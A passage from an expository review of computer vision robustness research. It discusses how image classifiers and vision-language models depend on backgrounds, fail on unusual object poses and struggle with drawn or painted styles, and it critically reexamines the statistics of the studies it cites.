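The paper also reports that about 35% of images require their background to be classified correctly. An image counts towards this figure if the network labels the original correctly but gets the Mixed-Rand version wrong. In that version, the background may point to another class and the object may be poorly cut out. "Require" is therefore too strong, because the network might recognise some of these objects against a neutral background.

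### From related to unrelated scenes

A background can fit an object more or less well. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, therefore tested a range of mismatches. They removed the objects from 1,137 ImageNet pictures, filled the holes with generated background, and pasted in objects from other classes. To measure how far apart two classes are, they used the last layer of ordinary classifiers, which holds one list of weights per class. If uᵢ and uⱼ are the lists for classes i and j,

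distance(i, j) = 1 − (uᵢ · uⱼ) / (|uᵢ| |uⱼ|)

The distance is 0 when the lists point in the same direction and grows as their directions diverge. Bersch and colleagues rescaled and averaged the distances from ten networks. This let them rank the classes for each background from most to least like the original object.

In all 35 models, including CLIP, accuracy tended to fall as the distance grew, dropping about 9 to 19 points from the closest classes to the most distant. The trend remained after controls for the object's size and position and for visible edges. Natural landscapes mostly caused the decline, while rooms, streets and other human surroundings more often had the opposite effect.

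The distance measures which classes look alike to a classifier, although the paper calls it semantic. When Bersch and colleagues measured distance with WordNet or CLIP's text network instead, the curves had a different shape. Distances based on image networks trained without labels reproduced the decline, so the decline isn't just an artefact of using classifiers to test classifiers.

In the same study, accuracy fell by 12 to 16 points when the object was placed on a black, white or noise background. Given only the background, six representative models correctly identified the missing object 13.3% of the time on average, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

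### A high average and a failing group

When most test pictures have the usual background, average accuracy can hide these failures. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) introduced *Waterbirds*, a dataset that makes them easy to measure. Each picture shows a waterbird or a landbird pasted onto a water or land background. The training set contains 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. A classifier that predicts the bird type from the background alone would be right on 4,555 of these 4,795 pictures, or 95%.

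Here is a made-up example with 1,000 pictures in roughly the same proportions:

| Group | Pictures | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 730 | 720 | 98.6% |
| Landbird on water | 40 | 28 | 70.0% |
| Waterbird on land | 10 | 4 | 40.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 220 | 208 | 94.5% |
| All | 1,000 | 960 | 96.0% |

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy of any group, here 40%. If the classifier got all ten waterbirds on land right, the average would rise only from 96.0% to 96.6%, but worst-group accuracy would rise to 70%, because landbirds on water would then be the lowest group. The measure depends on how the researcher defines the groups, and it does not show a weakness that is spread evenly across them, such as a failure on birds seen from behind.

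### Changing the training to reduce dependence on backgrounds

Group-robust training changes what the training program minimises. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over all pictures. The best-known group-robust method, Group DRO, computes the average loss of each group separately and lowers the largest:

minimise over the weights: max over groups g of (average loss in group g)

Suppose the waterbirds on land have an average loss of 2.0. They make up about 1.2% of the Waterbirds training set, so halving their loss lowers the overall average by only about 0.01. Under Group DRO, the same change lowers the training objective by 1.0 if their loss is still the largest of any group's after it is halved. To use Group DRO, someone must label both the bird and the background in each training picture.

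Last-layer retraining is based on the assumption that the network already detects the right features but combines them badly. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that ordinary training produces features of both the object and the background. Its method, DFR, trains the network normally, then freezes every layer except the last and retrains that one on a small set with the same number of pictures from each group. The background no longer predicts the class in this set, so using it would do little to improve the new last layer's predictions. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, point out that networks sometimes discard useful information before the last layer. Retraining on features they selected from all layers significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

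Both methods need some training pictures with unusual backgrounds. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, make such pictures instead. Their method, AutoBackSwap, works as follows:

1. People mark which squares of a coarse grid contain the object in a few hundred pictures (287 for Waterbirds).
2. A small network trains on these markings and then separates object from background in the whole training set.
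3. An image generator fills the hole left in each background.
4. During training, the program pastes each object onto randomly chosen backgrounds, varying its size, position and rotation.

Roder and Schweighofer compared the methods on Waterbirds with and without the 240 training pictures that break the usual pairing of bird and background. All four networks in the table are ResNet-50s:

| Method | Worst group, with the 240 | Average, with the 240 | Worst group, without them | Average, without them |
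|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 93.6% | 33.4% | 68.4% |
| Group DRO | 82.2% | 94.8% | 27.6% | 65.3% |
| Last-layer retraining (DFR) | 90.7% | 94.3% | 15.1% | 60.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | about 93% | 95.0% | 92.2% | 95.1% |

Without the 240 pictures, Group DRO and last-layer retraining did worse than ordinary training, because no remaining picture contradicted the background rule. AutoBackSwap lost almost no accuracy. The comparison is not quite even, because AutoBackSwap receives extra information about where the birds are, but marking 287 pictures on a coarse grid takes little work. A method by Chang, Adam and Goldenberg that uses the exact outline of every training bird reached only 79.1% accuracy in the worst group without the 240 pictures.

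The gains on Waterbirds look less certain when we compare studies, because label corrections and the rule for choosing the final network can matter as much as the remedy. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, report a worst-group accuracy of 88.5% for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training, on a version of the dataset with corrected labels. They quote 89.3% for Group DRO, seven points above the figure in the table. Part of that difference may come from how the final network was chosen. Researchers commonly keep the version with the best worst-group accuracy on validation pictures, but Roder and Schweighofer used plain accuracy so that the choice would not rely on background labels.

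Good results on one set of groups may not carry over to a slightly different set. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the smaller Waterbirds groups, and the worst-group accuracy of most existing methods fell notably. Removing one shortcut can also strengthen a network's reliance on another. When Xiao and colleagues trained on Mixed-Rand pictures, which have swapped backgrounds, accuracy rose by 17.3 points on such pictures but fell on original photographs.

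### Models trained on pictures from the web

CLIP did poorly on Waterbirds, although vision-language models train on far more varied scenes and so might depend less on any one background. Roder and Schweighofer measured its worst-group accuracy at 31.5%, below the 33.4% of the ResNet-50 trained without unusual pairings of bird and background. Qwen3-VL, a conversational model, reached 70.6% when instructed to ignore the background, and much less without that instruction. CLIP did better on Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds in six settings. On the hardest version, its worst-group accuracy was 79.9%, compared with 64.3% for AutoBackSwap. Roder and Schweighofer suggest that CLIP did well there because dogs are common on the web.

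CounterAnimal, a dataset published in 2024, tests CLIP with real photographs. According to *SwordBench* (2026), it has 45 kinds of animal from iNaturalist, a website for wildlife observations, and divides the photographs of each kind into those with a common background and those with an uncommon one. CLIP models are much less accurate on the uncommon backgrounds, and many researchers took this as evidence that CLIP relies on the surroundings.

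Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025) dispute that reading in *Concept Regions Matter*. They note that CounterAnimal's makers divided the pictures according to CLIP's accuracy, which builds some drop into the test. The two halves also differ in ways other than background, such as the poses of the flamingos.

Agarwal and colleagues tested which part of each picture led CLIP to a wrong answer. They grouped similar patches of the picture, blocked CLIP from using one group at a time, and measured how far the picture's similarity to the chosen label fell. They attributed an error to the background if the important patches lay mostly outside the animal. By this measure, the background drove 6.23% of the errors on common backgrounds and 7.26% on uncommon ones. In about 60% of all the errors, CLIP confused animals that look alike, such as a jaguar and a cheetah.

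These percentages are shares of the errors, and CLIP made more errors on the uncommon backgrounds. As shares of all pictures, background-driven errors were

common backgrounds: 32.1% wrong × 6.23% ≈ 2.0%

uncommon backgrounds: 46.6% wrong × 7.26% ≈ 3.4%

The increase of 1.4 points accounts for only about a tenth of the 14.5-point drop in accuracy. But this method probably misses one effect of the background. If a jungle background normally helps CLIP choose "jaguar" over "cheetah", CLIP may mislabel a jaguar elsewhere because the jungle is missing. The patches that support "cheetah" would still be on the animal, so the error would not count as background-driven.

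Removing the background avoids this problem. Janouskova and colleagues used an automatic detector to crop the CounterAnimal pictures to the animal. The accuracy gap between common and uncommon backgrounds shrank from 15.6 to 11.5 points for a ConvNeXtV2 trained on ImageNet, and from 9.5 to 7.9 points for SigLIP2, a vision-language model. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025), removing the background hardly changed the gaps of about 10% and 6% for two large CLIP models. The crops still contain a little background, but both sets of results indicate that the background explains only a minor part of the CounterAnimal gap. The rest probably comes from pose, size, picture quality and similar species.

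Agarwal and colleagues also built their own test, COVAR, in which an image-editing model places objects from 33 ImageNet classes in 20 different settings. CLIP's accuracy averaged 23.8 points lower than on the original photographs. It barely fell for a few classes but fell by more than 50% for others. The average drop is larger than the whole CounterAnimal gap. However, the researchers themselves argue that a fall in accuracy does not prove that a model relies on the background, and here the editing model may also have altered the objects.

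### Errors collected from a conversational model

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) starts from actual mistakes rather than backgrounds chosen in advance. GPT-4o answered 11,225 of 55,911 multiple-choice questions about pictures incorrectly. The model flagged 1,717 of these errors as possibly due to a misleading feature, and people confirmed 194 of them. In one example, the model describes a person walking with ski poles as skiing.

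For each case, the team generated ten pictures with the suspected feature and ten without it. They kept the case only if the feature lowered accuracy by 30 points or more for at least one of three models. The 124 remaining cases form SpuriVerse, and each contains one original picture and ten generated ones.

On the original pictures, all 15 models scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing, and the best reached 37.9%. These scores exaggerate the models' weakness, because Yang and colleagues selected questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, and other models tend to make similar mistakes. The results on the generated pictures are more informative. GPT-4o scored 47.0% on these, compared with 82.7% on ordinary questions from the same sources. However, this compares generated pictures with real ones, and the selection favours cases that are hard for at least one model.

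Backgrounds account for only some of the cases in SpuriVerse. The most prominent thing in the picture misled the model in 37% of cases, and an object that usually accompanies the wrong answer misled it in another 33%. The benchmark shows that conversational models make errors of this general kind, but it can't show how common background errors are in normal use. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

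Warning GPT-4o about misleading features raised its accuracy on the original pictures from 16% to 42%. Yang and colleagues got a larger gain by training a small Qwen model on generated pictures from some of the cases. Its accuracy on the cases held out for testing rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, although these made up only about 25 questions. They conclude that the model learned to avoid shortcuts in general. But the tempting answer is always wrong in this training set, so the model could instead have learned to avoid whichever answer seems obvious. That would help explain why it became about 14% less accurate on ordinary questions.

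### Naming an object that is not there

The most direct test of reliance on surroundings is to remove the object and ask whether it is there. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) did this with small open models of up to nine billion weights. The table gives how often the unmodified baseline wrongly reported the missing object:

| Picture | Wrongly reported the object |
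|---|---|
| Object masked out, background unchanged | 61.2% |
| Object removed and the hole filled in | 64.8% |
| Picture without the object but with its usual companions | 56.0% |

A mask can reveal the object's outline, but the rate was slightly higher when a program filled in the hole. Filling may also leave traces, but the third row involves no removal. Together, the three results make it unlikely that faulty editing is the main cause.

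Another possible explanation is that the models tend to answer "yes". The same paper includes a standard test in which half the questions are about an object in the picture and half are about a random object that is absent. Its figures imply that the three models wrongly answered "yes" for 19 to 23% of the absent objects. This is far below the 56 to 65% above, which suggests that an object's usual surroundings greatly increase false reports, although the two tests used different pictures. The higher rates apply only to scenes that strongly suggest the object.

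To correct the fault, the researchers trained the models to keep their answers on pictures that show the object and to lower the probability of "yes" on pictures of its surroundings alone. False reports fell to between 12 and 23%. The training rarely turned a correct answer into a wrong one, and when it did, the object was usually small, distant, ambiguous or largely hidden.

### When surroundings are useful

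Context matters most when the object provides little information. Beery and colleagues describe how biologists who cannot identify a blurred or half-hidden animal in a camera-trap picture look at the neighbouring frames. Janouskova and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people also use the scene to identify ambiguous objects. They object to the habit of calling every link between object and background "spurious".

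Cropping an image to its object can hurt or help a classifier. When SigLIP2 received only the cropped object, its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 82.1% to 77.2%, though some of the crops missed the right object. A ConvNeXt trained to identify fungi lost 2.6 points when it was trained and tested on crops, probably because many species grow only in certain habitats. Cropping helped where surroundings were unusual. On ObjectNet, which varies backgrounds among other things, it raised the accuracy of an ImageNet-trained ConvNeXtV2 from 25.7% to 39.3%.

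Janouskova and colleagues therefore classify both the crop and the whole picture, weight each answer by how clearly the detector found an object, and keep the more confident one. With this rule, SigLIP2 scored 82.4% on ImageNet and 84.3% on CounterAnimal's uncommon backgrounds, both slightly higher than with the whole picture alone. Some of the gain may come simply from combining two predictions.

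Probability theory explains when a background should influence the answer. If a bird's appearance doesn't depend on where it is, then

odds of waterbird = odds given the background × evidence from the bird

In the Waterbirds training set, the odds that a bird on land is a waterbird are 56 to 3,498, or about 1 to 62. Suppose one such bird has a bill and feet that are 30 times more likely on a waterbird than on a landbird. The combined odds are then 30 to 62, so "landbird" is the better answer for pictures from the same source. Where half the birds on land are waterbirds, the odds from the background are 1 to 1, and the combined odds that the same bird is a waterbird are 30 to 1. A classifier that still applies the old odds will wrongly answer "landbird".

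Context is useful when its link with the class still holds where the classifier will be used, and when clear evidence from the object can outweigh it. If either condition fails, context becomes a shortcut. Changing the background behind a clearly visible object tests the second condition, while whether the first holds depends on the application. A network used only at the same ten camera traps can reasonably rely on what it has learned about each location. Even there, Beery and colleagues note that rare and new events are often the most important. Such a network is biased against recognizing the first bobcat at a location because it has learned to expect other animals there.

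## Unusual poses and viewpoints

Unlike a new background, a new pose changes how the object itself looks, because turning the object hides some sides and reveals others. For example, a fire engine seen from below has an unfamiliar outline, and its windscreen and ladder are hidden. Rotating a photograph, one of the twelve distortions studied in 2018, does not test this because the picture still shows the same side of the object.

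### Searching the poses of a school bus

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used computer graphics to show a network one object from any direction. They bought 3D models of 30 objects from ImageNet classes. Twenty were vehicles, and the rest were things found near a street, such as a traffic light, an umbrella and a German shepherd. Each model is a mesh of small triangles covered with a realistic surface image.

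Six numbers determine the pose. Yaw turns the object about its vertical axis, like a car on a turntable, pitch tips its front up or down, and roll leans it to one side. The other three numbers move it sideways, up or down, and towards or away from the camera. If v is a corner of one of the triangles, its new position is

v′ = R(yaw) R(pitch) R(roll) v + t

where each R is a table of numbers that carries out one turn, and t is the shift.

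For each object, a program drew all six numbers at random, rendered the object on a plain greyish background and recorded the top prediction of Inception-v3, a convolutional network with 77% accuracy on ImageNet. It did this a million times per object under each of three lighting settings. The network's median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09%. On 36 ordinary views of each object, upright and turned in steps of 30 degrees, the network was right 83.23% of the time.

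The wrong answers varied widely, and the 30 objects together received 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels. Alcorn and colleagues could also search for a pose that produced a particular wrong label. Their program changed each number describing the pose slightly in both directions, rendered the object again, estimated which direction made the chosen label more probable, and took a small step that way. It reached the chosen label in a median of 92% of attempts, compared with 78% for random search. The chosen labels were ones that random search had already produced often for that object, so the result does not show that an object can be made to receive any label.

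### What the 3% measures

The figure of 3.09% is not the share of viewing angles that the network can handle, because the random poses also varied position and distance. The object's centre could be anywhere in the frame, which left parts of many nearby objects outside it. The program drew the distance evenly from a range of 28 units. Suppose an object just fills the frame from 4 units away. Its width shrinks in proportion to distance, so from 14 units it covers

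(4/14)² ≈ 8%

of the frame, and at least half of the random poses were farther away than that. In the average ImageNet class, the object covers about 36%. The network's correct answers were heavily concentrated among the nearer poses.

The comparison with 83.23% is also inexact because the ordinary views had a white background and came from a different rendering program. In addition, the 83.23% is an average, while the 3.09% is a median. The average over the 30 objects is higher, about 7.1%, because a few objects scored far higher than the rest, including the umbrella (49.9%) and the street sign (26.3%). The lowest scores were for the jeep (0.3%), the moving van (0.5%), the beach wagon (0.6%) and the minivan (0.7%). ImageNet's thousand classes include others that are similar to these, and labeling a minivan as a minibus counts as an error.

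Nobody tested people on the same random poses, so there is no human score to compare with the 3.09%. Alcorn and colleagues show many misclassified pictures that people can easily recognise, but they also call classifying an arbitrary pose "an ill-posed task". A person may also be unable to name a distant van seen from below.

Distance and position probably explain only a small part of the failure. In an appendix, Alcorn and colleagues ran the same random search on five balls. The error rate was 4 to 5% for three soccer balls, 47% for a volleyball and 48% for a ping-pong ball, and many of the wrong labels for the last two were reasonable, such as "golf ball". The balls were as likely as the vehicles to be small or partly outside the frame, but a ball looks much the same from every side. The control is imperfect, since the pattern on a soccer ball may be unusually easy to recognise at a distance,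 but it suggests that turning the object caused most of the errors.

### Small turns, shared errors and extra training

To measure sensitivity to small changes, Alcorn and colleagues took 100 correctly classified random poses of each object and changed one of the six numbers that define a pose at a time, trying 100 random values for each. A new pitch led to an error in 83% of cases, a new roll in 81% and a new yaw in 69%. The smallest turn that caused an error was typically 8.0 degrees of pitch, 9.2 degrees of roll or 10.3 degrees of yaw.

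These angles are easy to misread because they are the smallest rotations found to cause an error in 100 attempts, and most rotations of that size may have been harmless. The starting poses were also random ones that the network happened to classify correctly, not upright views. Because correct answers are so rare among random poses, such a pose is likely to have misclassified poses close by.

Other networks also failed on these poses. Alcorn and colleagues took 1,350 renders of each object that Inception-v3 had confidently mislabelled and gave them to AlexNet and ResNet-50, which mislabelled a median of 99.9% and 99.4% of them. AlexNet's figure is almost no evidence of shared errors, because it mislabelled 99.67% of random poses in another experiment in the same paper. The wrong labels themselves are more informative, because 27.7% of ResNet-50's errors and 10.1% of AlexNet's gave the same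 label as Inception-v3, far more than chance would produce with a thousand classes. A better-controlled comparison found that YOLOv3, a program that locates and names objects and was trained on a different image collection, tends to fail on the same poses as Inception-v3. YOLOv3 was right on 81.0% of the poses that Inception-v3 had labelled correctly and on 24.5% of those that Inception-v3 had mislabelled.

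Training on unusual poses helped a lot with the objects used in training but much less with new ones. Alcorn and colleagues added misclassified renders of 30 objects to AlexNet's training images. The median error on random poses of these objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. For seven new objects from the same classes, such as a different bus model, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%.

This resembles the noise experiments, in which a network learned to handle exactly the distortion it had trained on. But the test was narrow. The odd poses showed only one object per class, always on the same grey background, and the network could separate the 30 objects by any detail that differed between them. Alcorn and colleagues suspect that many more 3D models would help, but suitable ones were expensive and no large public collection existed.

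The researchers also checked whether the problem occurs in real photographs. They collected 150 photographs from the internet that Inception-v3 had mislabelled and rendered their own objects in the same poses. The network also mislabelled 98.3% of the renders that matched photographs with unusual views. Because the photographs were chosen for having fooled the network, they show that such failures occur with real pictures, but not how often.

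### Household objects photographed on request

Testing classifiers on unusual poses with real photographs requires pictures that people don't normally take. For *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) paid online workers to take such pictures at home. A worker chose an object from a list, and a phone app randomly assigned one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations for the photograph. The app showed the rotation as an animated box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, and the worker turned the object to match. The app never showed an example of the object, to avoid steering workers towards a typical one.

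The workers submitted 95,824 pictures. Barbu and colleagues removed about 48%, many of them photographs of screens, and kept 50,000 pictures of 313 kinds of object. They provided no training set and prohibited training on the pictures. Most objects are near the centre and mostly unobstructed, so ObjectNet is easier than ImageNet in those respects.

ImageNet includes 113 of ObjectNet's 313 classes. On ObjectNet's pictures of these classes, six networks published between 2012 and 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's. Networks that scored higher on ImageNet also scored higher on ObjectNet, but the gap did not close. ResNet-152 classified 29% of the ObjectNet pictures correctly. Seven people named the pictured objects correctly about 95% of the time, a figure that Barbu and colleagues call preliminary.

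They attribute the drop to the three things they varied. Accuracy differed between the best and worst settings by 15 points for the room, 20 for the rotation and 15 for the camera angle. However, they calculated these gaps by ranking the settings separately within each class and then averaging over the classes. This method produces a gap even if the settings make no difference, because some settings will score higher than others in each class by chance.

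A rough calculation shows how much this matters. An average class has about 160 pictures, or 40 per room. If ResNet-152's true accuracy were 29% in every room, the measured accuracy for one room would typically be off by

√(0.29 × 0.71 / 40) ≈ 7 points

and the best of four rooms would beat the worst by about twice that on average, or 15 points. The real chance gap is somewhat smaller, because the network's results vary less on classes that are very easy or very hard for it. But chance could still account for most of the reported effect of the room and a good part of the effect of the camera angle. The breakdown is weak evidence for how much each factor contributes. The same objection applies to the claim that accuracy mostly recovers when only the better settings are kept.

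As an exception to their own rule, Barbu and colleagues also retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the pictures. Accuracy on the 113 shared classes rose from 29% to 39% with eight pictures per class and to 50% with 64. With all 313 classes, accuracy was only 31% with 64 pictures per class. They conclude that the difficulty comes from the varied conditions and not from some peculiarity of the photographs that a network could quickly learn. This is plausible, but the experiment left the earlier layers unchanged. Those layers may have lacked the features needed for odd poses, and retraining them might have helped more.

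### How much cropping recovers

ObjectNet pictures show real rooms, often with several objects, but each picture has only one correct label, so some of the drop in accuracy might come from clutter. Borji (2021) tested this by drawing boxes around the labelled objects and running networks on the contents of the boxes. In his own runs, this raised accuracy by about 20 to 30% compared with using the whole scene. Compared with the figures Barbu and colleagues had published, he reports recovering about 10 to 15% of the loss. The estimates differ because his networks did worse on whole scenes than the networks in the published results.

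It is not entirely clear whether the 10 to 15% means percentage points or a share of the loss. Even if it means points, the reading more favourable to the networks, at least 25 of the original 40 to 45 points of the loss remain. Borji also concludes that the networks still do very badly on ObjectNet. Narrowing the picture from the box to the object's exact outline improved accuracy further.

*Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), which studied networks trained on much larger image collections, also found a solid improvement using Borji's boxes, while the pattern across its networks stayed the same. Janouskova and colleagues also found a gain from cropping ObjectNet pictures. So clutter and background explain a real part of the ObjectNet drop, but most of the drop remains for networks trained on ImageNet alone. Pose does not explain all of the remaining drop, because the household objects and the phone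 cameras also differ from what the networks saw in training.

### Turning one object at a time

*Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) separated rotation from the other changes. Abbas and Deny rendered 17 objects at a fixed size, each on two suitable backgrounds and a grey one, and turned each object about one axis at a time. They chose only objects that a ResNet-50 classified correctly more than 90% of the time within 10 degrees of upright. They tested 38 networks on 27,540 pictures of the objects at the remaining angles.

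Every network did worse on the turned objects, by 14.5 to 45.5 percentage points and by 29.5 on average. This drop is serious, but much smaller than the drop of about 80 points in the 2018 experiment, which also varied the objects' distance and position and combined three rotations.

Abbas and Deny measured how such changes combine. Turning an object about all three axes together cost each network another 6 to 16.5 points, and varying its size as well brought the total drop to between 24.5 and 78.2 points. A simple rule predicted most of these results:

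P(correct when turned and resized) = P(correct when turned) × P(correct when resized)

A network that correctly classifies 80% of rotated objects and 90% of resized ones should classify 72% correctly when both change. If each change halves a network's accuracy, the two together leave a quarter of it. Very low scores can therefore result from several moderate weaknesses.

The amount of training data mattered most. Networks trained on ImageNet's roughly one million images did worst, those trained on 14 million did better, and the best had trained on 300 million or more. CLIP was an exception, perhaps because it had no further training on the ImageNet classes. Network design and whether training used labels made little difference. The largest version of Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, had the smallest drop in accuracy. It was still right about 75% of the time when three rotations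 and a change of size were combined.

More training data did not fully explain the results. SWAG, a network trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, did no better than Noisy Student. Abbas and Deny point out that Noisy Student's training pictures had been rotated and slanted, while SWAG's had only been cropped and flipped. Noisy Student was accordingly very stable when the whole picture was rotated. It was less stable when only the object rotated in the plane of the picture and the background stayed upright, and less stable still when the object turned to show a different side. Rotating a flat picture cannot supply views of an object's back or underside.

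All the networks did worst when the object was rotated by about 90 degrees, and improved as the rotation approached 180. This is probably because an upside-down bus still has the outline of a bus, while a quarter turn often leaves only its roof or one end in view.

Poses that people see in daily life caused less trouble. Abbas and Deny also tested the networks on Common Objects in 3D, a collection of videos that people made by walking around real objects. Accuracy on ten kinds of object was on average 5.2 points lower than on ImageNetV2, a newer set of test photographs with mostly ordinary views. That drop was smaller than the 10.4 points the networks lost between the original ImageNet and ImageNetV2. However, the videos don't cover poses such as an upside-down bench, because the people filming only walked around the objects.

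### People with and without enough time

None of these studies properly measured people on the same pictures. Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) did, in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, using 147 renders of 51 objects on a plain background. The object is upright in 51 renders and turned in the other 96. The observer chooses between two names, one of them correct, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

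Twenty-four people took part. Half saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, followed by half a second of flickering coloured noise. Only then did the two names appear. Afterwards everyone did the test again with no time limit. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for people and for some of the models:

| Observer | Upright | Turned |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0 | 98.9 |
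| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0 | 88.4 |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2 | 69.8 |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6 | 67.1 |
| SWAG, the best of the five | 100 | 70.1 |
| SigLIP | 98.0 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 84.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1 | 62.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 97.7 |

With enough time, people had no measurable difficulty with the turned objects, but the five networks without language training had great difficulty. Their scores overstate how many objects they recognised, because a guess is right half the time. If SWAG had recognised a share k of the pictures and guessed on the rest, its score would be k + (1 − k)/2, so its score of 70.1% implies that k is only about 40%.

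The networks were nearly perfect on the upright renders, so their failures came from the poses rather than from the artificial images. They also scored between 91 and 100% on objects turned by up to 10 degrees from their usual pose. This supports the cautious reading of the 8-to-10-degree errors found in 2018, which is that small turns rarely cause errors near the upright view and mainly cause them at poses that are already difficult.

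### Pictures chosen with the help of one network

Ollikka and colleagues used Noisy Student to select the turned pictures, then left it out of the comparison. They rendered each object in 180 random rotations and picked one that Noisy Student labelled correctly and one that it got wrong. It got all 180 right for six objects, so there are 96 turned pictures instead of 102. They also took the wrong name in each pair from Noisy Student's answers, which puts other networks at a disadvantage because they tend to make the same mistakes. On the pictures that Noisy Student had got wrong, the five networks averaged 54.2%, hardly better than guessing.

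Ollikka and colleagues therefore looked separately at the pictures that Noisy Student had got right. The five networks averaged 80.0% on these pictures, and people with unlimited time were nearly perfect. This comparison is more convincing because choosing pictures that a strong network can recognise should favour the networks, yet they still trailed people by almost 20 points.

The selection does exaggerate the overall gap. Nearly half of the turned pictures are ones that Noisy Student failed on, while Ollikka and colleagues put its failure rate on random poses at only 14.5%. With that mixture, the average of the five networks would be

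0.855 × 80.0 + 0.145 × 54.2 ≈ 76%

instead of 67.1%, which is still far below the human score.

### What the extra time may be for

People who saw a picture for 40 milliseconds did about as badly as the networks on turned objects. Compared with unlimited viewing, their accuracy fell by 8 points on upright objects and by 29 points on turned ones, so people seem to need more than a short glimpse only when the view is unusual. Ollikka and colleagues cite a similar finding from a 1985 experiment by Pierre Jolicoeur, in which the time people needed to name a sketched object grew in proportion to how far it was tilted from upright.

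The paper suggests that the brain may need longer to collect enough detail from a difficult picture. Another possible explanation is that signals have to pass back and forth between areas of the visual system. Earlier research suggests that this exchange begins about 80 milliseconds after a picture appears, and a burst of noise would interrupt it. Exchanges with areas outside the visual system, including those that direct eye movements, seem to start only after about 150 milliseconds, so they could not explain why accuracy on turned objects had already risen from 69.8% to 88.4% between the two short displays.

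The further rise to 98.9% in the unlimited test is harder to interpret, because people could check the two names against the picture while looking at it and had already seen every picture once. Ollikka and colleagues expect the earlier glimpse to have had a negligible effect, but the visible names could have helped a good deal. The difference in results between 40 and 150 milliseconds is better evidence for extra processing, because those two tests differed only in display time and participants.

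Standard networks and people who had 40 milliseconds tended to fail on different pictures. Measured by error consistency, the networks agreed with one another much more than with these people. All five networks chose "matchstick" for a stretcher, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people saw that the whole object could not be a match. People had trouble telling a jellyfish from a lampshade, but the networks could, probably from the fine pattern on the jellyfish's body. So although the networks matched people's accuracy at 40 milliseconds, this does not suggest that more processing time would make them recognize objects as people do. These results also show that the human scores from the earlier distortion tests, which displayed pictures for 200 milliseconds, probably understate what people can do when the object is turned.

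### Vision-language models

The vision-language models in the same test ranged from below chance to the human level. On turned objects, Claude 3 Opus scored 45.8%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 96.6% and Gemini 1.5 Flash 97.7%. With only 96 pictures of turned objects, each picture counted for about one percentage point, so the two Gemini models and people with unlimited time were practically equal.

Ollikka and colleagues suggest that conversational models may benefit from reading the two names and then reconsidering the picture, as people can. But SigLIP, which only measures how well a picture matches each name and cannot reconsider, did as well as GPT-4o. This is a reason to doubt that reconsidering matters much. A larger or more varied set of training pictures could explain both models' scores, which would agree with what Abbas and Deny found for ordinary networks.

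Gemini may also have done well because its training data included pictures of the 3D models, which were available on a public website. Google has published too little about that data for outsiders to check. On the pictures that Noisy Student had failed on, rephrasing the question lowered Gemini's score from 95% to 91% and raised GPT-4o's from 76% to 78%, which still left Gemini 13 points ahead.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. If Gemini's result was genuine, unusual poses were already no longer a general obstacle for such models. A much clearer test of current models would use newly made objects that have never been online and ask the model to name each one freely instead of choosing between two options.

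## Drawings, paintings and other styles

A network that easily recognises a school bus in a photograph can fail to recognise it in a pencil sketch, even one drawn from the most familiar side. The sketch keeps the outline and the arrangement of the parts, but lacks the yellow paint, the shine of the metal and the street behind the bus. The image statistics also change, because a photograph is full of gradual shading while a line drawing is mostly thin dark strokes on an empty page. However, *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which people recognised scenes in line drawings as quickly and accurately as in photographs.

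The silhouettes, edge drawings and style-transfer images described earlier were made from photographs. Three other collections, PACS, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, contain pictures that people drew, painted or built. These are closer to the images a classifier might be given in use, but less controlled. A cartoonist may enlarge an elephant's ears or leave out its legs, so the shape can change along with the style.

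### Seven classes in four styles

Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) introduced the PACS dataset in *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization*. It is named after its four styles: photo, art painting, cartoon and sketch. They took the pictures from Google Images and three existing collections, and kept seven classes that these sources shared: dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. In the standard test, a network trains on three styles and classifies pictures in the fourth.

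The table gives the results for an AlexNet that had already trained on ImageNet. The picture counts come from *Fuse and Attend* (2022).

| Style left out of training | Pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Photo | 1,670 | 87.7% |
| Art painting | 2,048 | 63.3% |
| Cartoon | 2,344 | 63.1% |
| Sketch | 3,929 | 54.1% |

On average, leaving a style out of training lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points, twice the drop in an older benchmark that contained only photographs. Sketches were the hardest style, even for a network trained on cartoons and paintings, probably because they are the only pictures in PACS without colour. A network can learn to rely on colour in training, but the test sketches have none.

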